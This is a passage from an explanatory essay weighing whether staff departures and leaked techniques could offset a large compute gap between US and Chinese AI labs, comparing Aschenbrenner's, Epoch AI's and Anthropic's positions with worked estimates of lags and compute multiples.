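Epoch AI, by contrast, doubts that gossip, staff movement and reconstruction from public information could make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, partly because knowledge also flows from smaller companies to larger ones. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Anthropic, which lobbies for tighter export controls, cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

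The two positions are compatible if the advantages in chips and techniques multiply. If a Chinese follower had an 11-fold disadvantage in chips and were also 18 months behind in techniques, its total disadvantage on Aschenbrenner's trend would be about 62-fold. If departures cut the lag in techniques to 4.5 months, the total would be about 17-fold. Departures would have removed most of the advantage that came from secrecy, but the follower would still be far behind because of chips. So Aschenbrenner has good reason to worry about what people take with them, and Epoch AI is probably right that it wouldn't be enough to let a follower catch up.

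The multiplication doesn't work if there are secrets that no amount of compute can replace. This was Aschenbrenner's main fear in 2024. He expected labs to run out of new training text and thought that whoever solved this, perhaps through reinforcement learning, would get years ahead unless the method leaked. The method behind reasoning models was arguably the first of this kind, and Chinese companies had it within about ten weeks of OpenAI's announcement, apparently without anyone from OpenAI. That counts against his forecast, though OpenAI had announced the main idea, which a closed project would not do.

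Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months without a merger, by tightening the chip controls and stopping distillation. That range includes the 18 months in the closed column, but it refers to a lead in the models themselves, and Anthropic's plan would leave researchers free to change jobs.

The growing use of AI in research could change how much one person's knowledge is worth. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Anthropic expects frontier models to help build their own successors.

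In some ways this would make a departing researcher less useful. More of a lab's know-how would be in its AI systems and the records of their experiments, which nobody can memorize. Followers could also use their own AI systems to try hundreds of possible recipes, which would speed up independent discovery. Experience debugging large training runs would be less valuable if the new employer's AI systems could do the debugging.

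But knowing which idea works could matter more if AI systems speed up building. Suppose a follower needs 18 months to learn an idea and four to build it. Departures that cut the learning time to 4.5 months would shorten the whole process from 22 months to 8.5, or by 61%. If AI systems cut the build to one month, the same departures would shorten the process from 19 months to 5.5, or by 71%, and a single sentence from a former employee would account for most of the time saved.

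Faster research would also make each month saved worth more compute. If AI systems doubled the rate of algorithmic progress that Aschenbrenner assumes, saving 13.5 months would be equivalent to having about 13 times as much compute, which is more than the whole gap in chips.
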